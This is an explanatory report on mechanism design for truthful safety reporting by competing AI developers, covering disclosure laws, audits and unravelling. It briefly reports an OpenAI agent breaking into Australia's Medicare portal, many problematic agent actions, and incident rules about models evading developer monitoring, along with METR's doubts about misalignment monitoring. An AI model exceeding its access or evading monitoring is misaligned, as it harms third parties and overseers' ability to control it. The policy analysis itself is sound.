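# Automated mechanism design for getting competing AI developers to report safety test results truthfully

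## What does it mean to get an AI developer to report its safety tests truthfully?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test those models for dangerous abilities like breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company learns the results first, and regulators, rivals and the public mostly learn what the company tells them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for situations like this, where the people who hold the information may benefit from distorting it. Automated mechanism design uses a computer to search for the best rule for one particular setting, so nobody has to derive a general rule by hand. Nobody appears to have published an application of the method to AI developers, so any example with two developers has to use invented numbers.

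The problem is much older than AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), describes people who share the cost of a joint project and understate how much they would benefit, in order to pay less. An AI developer that would privately welcome an industry-wide slowdown has a similar reason to keep quiet if the developers that say so have to slow down the most.

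### What outsiders cannot see

A company can report test results by simply stating what its internal tests found, or by sharing full transcripts that outside evaluators could use to verify the results and spot faulty methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) covers both options and cautions that transcripts may contain hazardous details, such as information about a specific pathogen, that could leak.

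Companies also hold records of incidents. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The article's unnamed sources said that many of these cases were not yet public and that most had caused no known real-world harm.

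Outsiders may also not know how strong a company's unreleased models are. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model it calls "Model 2", which is apparently stronger than its top model, Mythos, and that as of August 2026 the company had no plan to release it. Outsiders know of the model because Anthropic mentioned it in a risk report.

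A safety regulator might share some of the reasons for this secrecy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that details of how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new model long before release, and that news of a big shift towards internal use could push those rivals to speed up. Anthropic says it redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview because some passages would make misuse easier and others are commercially sensitive. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent evaluation group, a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

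How much a developer would lose from a delay is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to judge. The loss from three more months of safety work depends on the developer's contracts, its cash and its own guess about how close its rivals are. No test measures this loss, and a developer arguing against a pause has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

### False reports, silence and tests that nobody ran

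A developer may misreport a test result, withhold it, or never run the test. These failures call for different remedies, and an outsider often cannot tell which has happened.

Calling a report false requires a fact that it contradicts, and safety evidence is often too ambiguous to provide one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Although METR had seen the private version of the report and much other non-public data, it wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its parallel assessment had several plausible interpretations. A rule against lying would not have settled this dispute, because it was about what the evidence meant.

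A developer can fail to report a problem first because it hasn't found it, and then because it hasn't disclosed what it found. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and the company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. So OpenAI had apparently not found the breach in its own records for up to 54 days, and then knew about it for at least 29 more before telling the agency. It is unclear how much of that last month OpenAI spent checking the facts.

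There is also no agreed limit on how late a developer can disclose an incident. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a policy under which it would rate each new model on four kinds of risk, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-September the company had published no such ratings for the major models it had released since. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached California's disclosure law; OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. Outsiders cannot tell from the missing ratings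 whether the company never assessed the models or did so without publishing the results.

Mechanism design deals most directly with false reports. It can also handle silence if the rule attaches a fixed consequence to it, because "no report" then becomes one more report a developer can choose. Tests that were never run are harder to handle. Even if the rule gets every developer to report truthfully, one that never ran the test can truthfully say it does not know the result, and it may prefer not to find out if reporting a bad result would hurt it.

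### Types, mechanisms and priors

A participant's *type* is what it privately knows, which here means its safety test result and the preferences that result gives it. In the simplest version, a developer is one of two types. An *alarmed* developer has seen an alarming result and wants to delay release to fix the problem, provided its rival delays too. A *confident* developer has seen no such result and would rather release.

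The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. One outcome might be a joint pause, in which both developers delay release to fix safety problems. Outcomes can also include payments where the law allows them. In a *direct* mechanism, each participant can only report its type.

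In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) propose having a computer design a new mechanism for each setting. In their formulation, a setting has a set of outcomes $O$, and each participant $i$ has a set of possible types $\Theta_i$ and a utility function $u_i(\theta_i, o)$, which gives the value of outcome $o$ to that participant when its type is $\theta_i$. The designer also assumes a *prior*, a probability distribution over types, for example that each developer has a 30% chance of being alarmed. All of this is common knowledge except the participants' actual types, which are private. If a bad result for one developer makes a bad result for the other more likely, perhaps because they train their models in similar ways, the designer needs a joint distribution over both developers' types.

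When payments are possible, economists usually assume *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that a participant's utility is the value of the outcome plus the money it receives:

$$u_i = v_i(\theta_i, x) + t_i$$

Here $x$ is the decision (pause or release) and $t_i$ is the payment to participant $i$, which is negative if the participant pays. The assumption makes the mathematics much easier, but Conitzer and Sandholm call it "quite unrealistic" because it describes someone who is neutral towards risk, does not care what happens to friends or enemies, and values money independently of everything else. Competing companies may well meet none of these conditions.

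A *participation constraint* requires that no participant end up worse off than under the status quo. It matters wherever a developer can withdraw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review for METR, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any of the text, though it redacted nothing. A company with a veto can always return to having no published review, so such an arrangement lasts only as long as the company expects to lose nothing by it.

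The constraint can rule out good outcomes. In the Academy's example, Erika might sell a piano to Peter, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. If taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money, no rule can make the sale happen exactly when Peter values the piano more than Erika does. If their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible rule produces a sale only when his valuation exceeds hers by at least a quarter.

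One mechanism *Pareto-dominates* another, or the status quo, if it is at least as good for every participant and better for at least one. Suppose a rule makes both developers pause when both are alarmed and changes nothing otherwise. It Pareto-dominates the status quo if alarmed developers prefer the joint pause and everyone reports truthfully. The comparison covers only participants, so two developers could both like an arrangement that is bad for everyone else, unless the designer includes the public's interest in the objective.

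### Two standards of truthfulness

Write $o(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$ for the outcome, including any payments, when participant $i$ reports $\theta_i$ and the others report $\theta_{-i}$. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if, for every participant $i$, every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\hat\theta_i$ and every combination of reports by the others,

$$u_i\big(\theta_i, o(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\theta_i, o(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big).$$

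It is *Bayesian truthful* if the same inequality holds on average over the others' types, weighted by the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[u_i(\theta_i, o(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[u_i(\theta_i, o(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}))\big].$$

The dominant-strategy standard requires that truthful reporting be each developer's best choice whatever the others report, while the Bayesian standard requires only that it be the best choice on average, if the others are truthful and the assumed probabilities are right.

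An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer has an alarming test result. If it admits the result, it gains 6 when its rival admits one too, because both then pause, and loses 2 when the rival reports nothing alarming, because it then delays alone. Hiding the result gives 0. Telling the truth is not a dominant strategy, because hiding is better when the rival reports nothing alarming. If the rival is truthful and has an alarming result with probability $p$, telling the truth gains the developer $6p - 2(1-p) = 8p - 2$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one quarter. Under the assumed prior of 30%, the developer gains 0.4 on average by telling the truth. If the real figure is 20% and the developer knows it, it loses 0.4 on average by telling the truth, so it hides the result even though the rule induces truthful reporting under the assumed prior.

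Conitzer and Sandholm note that dominant-strategy truthfulness needs no agreed probabilities and survives irrational behaviour by the others, while the Bayesian standard has neither advantage. Designers still use the Bayesian one because it often allows better outcomes. (A further standard, ex post equilibrium, differs from the dominant-strategy one only when one developer's result says something about another's model.)

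The second-price auction is the textbook case in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of lecture notes, states the theorem that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid can do better, whatever rivals bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $80, a bid of $100 wins at a price of $80, for a gain of $20. Bidding $90 or $500 would give the same result, while bidding $70 would lose the auction and miss the gain. If the highest rival bid is $120, a bid of $100 loses and the bidder pays nothing, while a bid of $130 would win the painting at a loss of $20.

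In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If the winner instead pays her own bid, a bidder who values the item at $100 can gain nothing by bidding $100, so she bids less. A safety rule has the same flaw if a developer's reported result directly sets the length of its own delay, because the developer can shorten the delay by misreporting the result.

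### The revelation principle

A regulator could use endless different mechanisms, such as running several rounds of negotiation, selling permits, or asking each developer to guess the other's result. The *revelation principle* makes the search manageable: a truthful direct mechanism can achieve whatever any mechanism achieves in equilibrium, when each participant's strategy is a best response to the others'. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Maskin and Myerson, extended it to the Bayesian case later that decade.

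The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which participant $i$ sends the message $s_i(\theta_i)$ when its type is $\theta_i$. We then add an interface. Each participant reports a type to the interface, which sends the original mechanism the equilibrium message for that type. If a participant of type $\theta_i$ could gain by reporting a false type $\hat\theta_i$, it could also have gained in the original game by sending $s_i(\hat\theta_i)$ instead of $s_i(\theta_i)$. This contradicts the assumption that $s_i(\theta_i)$ was its best message. So each participant does best by reporting its true type, and the outcomes are the same as before.

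Suppose every developer facing some licensing procedure would report a danger score two points below the true one. In the truthful version of the procedure, developers report the true score and the procedure subtracts the two points. Developers can now be honest, partly because the designer has promised not to make full use of what they report, but the licensing decisions are no better than before.

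The best truthful direct mechanism is as good as the best mechanism of any kind, so if no truthful direct mechanism reaches a designer's goal, no other mechanism does. With two developers and two types each, a direct mechanism without lotteries or payments is a list of four outcomes, one for each pair of reports. The list must satisfy four inequalities for Bayesian truthfulness, or eight for dominant-strategy truthfulness, and a computer can search for lists that do.

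The principle rests on three assumptions that matter here. First, the designer must keep its word. If developers suspect that the licensing authority will use the true score without making the subtraction, they will go back to shaving the score they report. Second, participants must be free to send any report. The proof requires that a participant of type $\theta_i$ could have sent $s_i(\hat\theta_i)$ in the original game, which may not hold if that message included a document that only a developer with a clean test could produce. Third, participants must maximise expected utility. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) gives an example in which the principle fails for people who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model in which they distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains.

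A mechanism with a truthful equilibrium may also have equilibria in which participants lie. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds across all settings only for a designer who assumes that participants will play the designer's preferred equilibrium. The proof uses a game with two participants, who both get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and both get −1 if only one of them lies. Both telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both lying. Adding a third message to the game can remove the lying equilibrium, but no direct mechanism can do so without giving up some of the designer's best result. Similarly, two AI developers that each expect the other to hide its results could both end up hiding them, even under a rule that is Bayesian truthful. Whitmeyer also shows that if the designer can use payments freely,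 utility is quasi-linear, types are independent and each participant's values depend only on its own type, the designer can adjust the payments so that truth is the only equilibrium, at almost no loss.

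## What must AI developers disclose today, and what stays private?

Four arrangements cover most of what the leading AI developers have to disclose at the end of 2026. California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies a recognised way to meet them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary pledges that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026.

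| Arrangement | Who reports what, and to whom | Who checks | Cost of a false or missing report | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. | The Office reviews incident reports. The law requires no outside audit. | Up to $1 million per violation | They see the published documents, minus redactions, but not the reports to the Office. |
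| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers produce much the same documents, and send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. | That office reviews incident reports. The law requires no outside audit. | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that signed the code's safety chapter also send it a risk report on each model. | The AI Office, which can test models itself, and under the code usually outside evaluators too | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly not, though companies may publish summaries. |
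| White House Accord | An internal team and an outside auditor examine the company's safety controls, and a committee of its board reviews compliance. | An auditor that the company hires | No legal penalty | They see the company's roadmap for safety controls. No deadline covers the release of audit findings. |

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have heavier duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with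 a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

Each time a company releases a new model to outside users, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It does not have to publish a report on a model it has not released, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". Instead, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. If it has made no such assessment, it has nothing to summarise. The company's framework must cover internal use, but the company writes that framework itself.

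Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so a later investigator should at least find the evidence intact.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects developers that make honest mistakes, but it probably also makes the ban hard to enforce when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a warning threshold.

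Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrow enough that most near misses would fall outside it. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm at the catastrophic level. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This counts even if it causes no harm, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

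According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosures, and narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The final penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

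The law's protection for whistleblowers may do more than the fine to discourage lying, because any employee who knows the true result could report a false one. Companies must not stop employees who work on critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, or retaliate against those who do. If such an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

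New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the act moved closer to California's law but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Developers also need the state's agreement on their schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California they set it themselves. The new office can write further reporting rules. However, the final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

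California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so rivals cannot get them that way. Officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government. They will also publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier companies, rivals may sometimes be able to guess which company had an incident.

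Neither law lets officials delay a release because of a bad test result or makes one developer's duties depend on another's report. In mechanism design terms, developers send messages, but fines are the only outcome that depends on those messages.

### Europe

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American states. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that signed the code's safety chapter also send the Office a report on each model's risks when they release the model. They normally have to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, for example when a company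 has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code requires a first incident report within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with €500 million in turnover and rises with turnover above that, while the American maximums are fixed regardless of company size. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a company can give the Commission details that its rivals never see.

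The EU stands out because the Commission can run its own tests, so a developer that leaves out an embarrassing test cannot be sure the result will stay unknown. How much this deters developers depends on how often the Commission uses the power, which it has held for only a few months, and on how good its testers are.

### The White House Accord

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, with scope for federal legislation later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

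The Accord contained no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

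The Accord also does not define who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves open what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that the Accord leaves this gap. If an auditor finds something serious, the developer decides what to do. None of the pledges makes one company's release depend on another's test results.

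### How much do companies disclose in practice?

The best systematic evidence concerns an older set of White House pledges. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on each one. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

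The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places and each scored at least 60%. The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Companies promised publication in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. High scores are also uncertain evidence of conduct, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and a company could gain points with a document that no outsider had checked. The evidence also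 predates the duties in all four current arrangements. The finding most relevant to the Accord is that the 2023 pledges included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion and allow the public to verify it.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuit of aims the developer did not intend) was low. The withheld examples led the reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

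The reviewers still thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader of the public version could therefore have judged the risk correctly but overestimated the monitoring, without Anthropic making any false statement. A ban on false statements doesn't cover an omission like this unless a court finds it misleading.

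Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the examples and letting the criticism appear. But this also makes the case unrepresentative, because developers with worse evidence have less reason to invite a reviewer. The gap between public and private evidence may well be larger at companies that nobody has reviewed.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is a useful test of the incident rules. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August 2026 but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

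SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this breach to anyone. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In that case, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August at the latest. Even then, the report would have gone to an office in California or New York that had no duty to pass it on to Australia.

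The longest delay in the case came before OpenAI found the breach in its own records, so it would not have violated either state's deadline. Both deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, and neither state sets a standard for how thoroughly a developer must look for incidents. A company with poor monitoring therefore has to report fewer incidents and can report them later.

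### What auditors would see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Depending on the audit, the experts would get access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and could define their own tests and criteria instead of checking only those the company selected.

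The proposal tries to make this access safe for the company. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, because a model can change within days of an audit.

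Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 relies less on the company's own statements and requires more access. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company.

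So a company that met the recommended near-term goal could still deceive its auditors about something important. Level 2 would make this harder because auditors would conduct interviews and review internal records, but a regulator could not treat a clean audit as proof that a report was true.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the developer pays them and can replace them. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Several of the proposal's many authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so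 they have some stake in the growth of auditing. They also know first-hand how much developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment today.

### Which rules reward the truth?

None of the four arrangements pays a developer for reporting a bad result or lowers its penalty for coming forward early. Confidentiality is the nearest thing to a reward. A developer that reports an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services reveals less to its rivals than one that publishes it, so it has less reason to hide the incident. But most test results would appear in the summaries that accompany a new model, which are public.

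California and New York require developers to be truthful about the safety tests they have run, but mostly let them choose which tests to run. Suppose a developer's newest model does alarmingly well on a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon. If the developer publishes the result, its customers and rivals learn of it, and the developer gets nothing in return under SB 53. If it publishes a false summary, it risks a fine of up to $1 million and exposure by one of its own staff. Whether that is enough to deter it depends on how likely it is to get caught. If its framework never promised this test, it could probably have skipped the test without breaking the law.

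The two laws may even discourage ambitious promises. Both allow fines for a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a company that commits to demanding tests takes on more legal risk than one that writes something vague. The allegation that OpenAI broke California's law by not publishing risk ratings arose only because the company had published a policy of making them. New York's requirement that the framework describe the company's approach "in detail" may limit the incentive to be vague, depending on how strictly the new office reads it.

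The EU requires truthful reporting, backed by a larger fine, and leaves the developer less control over what gets tested. The Accord doesn't require a truthful report to anyone outside the company, and it lets the developer choose the auditor and the scope of the audit. Giving auditors the access that Brundage and colleagues propose would remove much of that choice.

Developers disclose some things that no rule clearly requires, so money and law can't fully explain their behavior. Anthropic let METR publish a critical review that it could have vetoed, and OpenAI has disclosed a series of incidents involving its agents. They may be protecting their reputations, responding to their own staff, or trying to disclose information before it leaks. But the current rules give developers no way to report some information. For example, a developer with an alarming result might be willing to delay releasing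 its model if its rival delayed too, and none of the four arrangements lets it report this without the risk of delaying alone.

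## When does a developer gain by hiding a test result, and when does revealing one raise the risk?

A developer doesn't always gain by hiding a bad test result, because outsiders may guess the result from the silence. Economists call this effect *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. It applies to *hard evidence*, meaning proof that its holder can hide but not forge.

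Suppose a regulator delays each new model according to how risky it thinks the model is. In this invented example, it imposes no delay for a good test result, 6 months for a middling one and 12 months for a bad one, and all three results are equally likely. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would impose the average delay of 6 months, so a developer with a good result would publish it and release at once. The regulator would then infer that the silent developers had middling or bad results and delay them by 9 months, so a developer with a middling result would also publish and wait only 6. Only developers with bad results would stay silent, and the regulator would delay them by 12 months, the same as if they had published. They would gain nothing by hiding their results, even though no law required disclosure.

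This argument holds only if disclosure itself does the developer little harm. Suppose that publishing a result gives away secrets worth as much to the developer as 4 months of delay. A developer with a good result still publishes, but one with a middling result would now lose the equivalent of 10 months by publishing and only 9 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The developer with a bad result can then stay silent too without being told apart from it, and avoids 3 months of delay.

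The argument can also fail when the regulator has only a few options. Suppose it can only allow or block a release, and it blocks a model only if it expects the model to deserve more than 7 months of delay. If every developer stays silent, the regulator expects each model to deserve 6 months, so it allows them all, including those with bad results, and a developer with a good result gains nothing by publishing it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) analyses this kind of failure. In one of its examples, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer expects a quality of at least 0.75. A seller who always reveals the exact quality makes a sale a quarter of the time, but one who reveals only whether it is above 0.5 makes a sale half the time, because the average quality above 0.5 is 0.75.

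Full disclosure is still possible in these settings if the regulator treats every silent developer as unsafe. But a regulator that decides only between release and no release can't count on unravelling to produce it.

### When outsiders can't tell whether anyone ran the test

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that a result exists. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can hide bad news when they could plausibly have no news. OpenAI's missing risk ratings left outsiders similarly unsure whether results existed.

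Return to the regulator that can choose any length of delay, and suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer never ran the test. An untested model deserves 6 months on average. If developers publish good and middling results and hide bad ones, the silent group contains three untested developers for every one with a bad result. The regulator delays them all by the group's average:

$$\frac{3 \times 6 + 1 \times 12}{4} = 7.5 \text{ months}$$

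A developer with a bad result therefore saves 4.5 months by hiding it, and an honest developer that never ran the test waits 1.5 months longer than it should. If only 10% of developers were untested, a developer that reported nothing would wait 10.5 months, and hiding a bad result would save only 1.5. A public record of who has run which test would further reduce the gain from hiding without revealing any results.

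### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they find would address hidden results, but it would also give them less to gain from looking for bad news. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, examined in 1994 how such duties affect sellers who can choose whether to investigate what they are selling.

In the example with 50% untested developers, running the test under voluntary disclosure shortens a developer's average delay by 3 months. A developer that runs it waits 0, 6 or 7.5 months, which averages 4.5, and one that doesn't waits 7.5. If the law instead compels developers to disclose every result, and they all comply, the regulator can believe a developer that reports having no result, and delays it by 6 months. A developer that runs the test then waits 0, 6 or 12 months, which also averages 6. Testing no longer saves any time, so a developer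 that cares only about delay won't pay even a small amount to do it.

Real developers have other reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster caused by their own model. Still, a duty to report results works much better alongside a duty to run the tests. If the regulator treated an untested model like one with a bad result and delayed it by 12 months, running the test would save 6 months on average. The regulator would have to name the tests in advance, a choice that California and New York mostly leave to the developers.

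Even then, a developer may have room to choose how it tests. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who secretly chooses what to investigate, at no cost, and then reports to a receiver who knows that the sender wants to look good. What the sender finds limits what she can claim. If she can prove at least some good news, the receiver learns everything she found, and she influences the receiver by choosing what not to find out. A developer could do this by running a short test that is unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability and reporting the result honestly.

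Escudé also finds that the receiver does best when the sender can credibly prove only the best news, with conclusive evidence, and can't verify any weaker claim. The sender then gains nothing from a vague test, so she runs a fully informative one and reveals what it shows. For AI, this would mean giving developers no credit for partial reassurance. But the result depends on a conclusive test being available, and for some risks there isn't one. METR's reviewers, for example, didn't think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment.

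### What rivals learn from a result

A regulator uses a test result to judge a model's safety, but a rival may care more about what it reveals about the model's capabilities. If a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended computer systems, its rivals learn roughly how strong the model is. So the effect of publishing depends on how rivals respond.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the first model of this problem, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's system works, where $e$ measures the enmity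 between the teams. When $\mu$ is high, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters a lot ($e=1$, $\mu=2$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little ($e=0.5$, $\mu=0.5$) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

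In both rows, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, but developers can hardly avoid learning about their own models. The disclosure choice is therefore between the last two columns, and either can be safer. When capabilities are private, weak teams take the risks, so the danger is greatest when both teams happen to be weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety if its rival is close behind.

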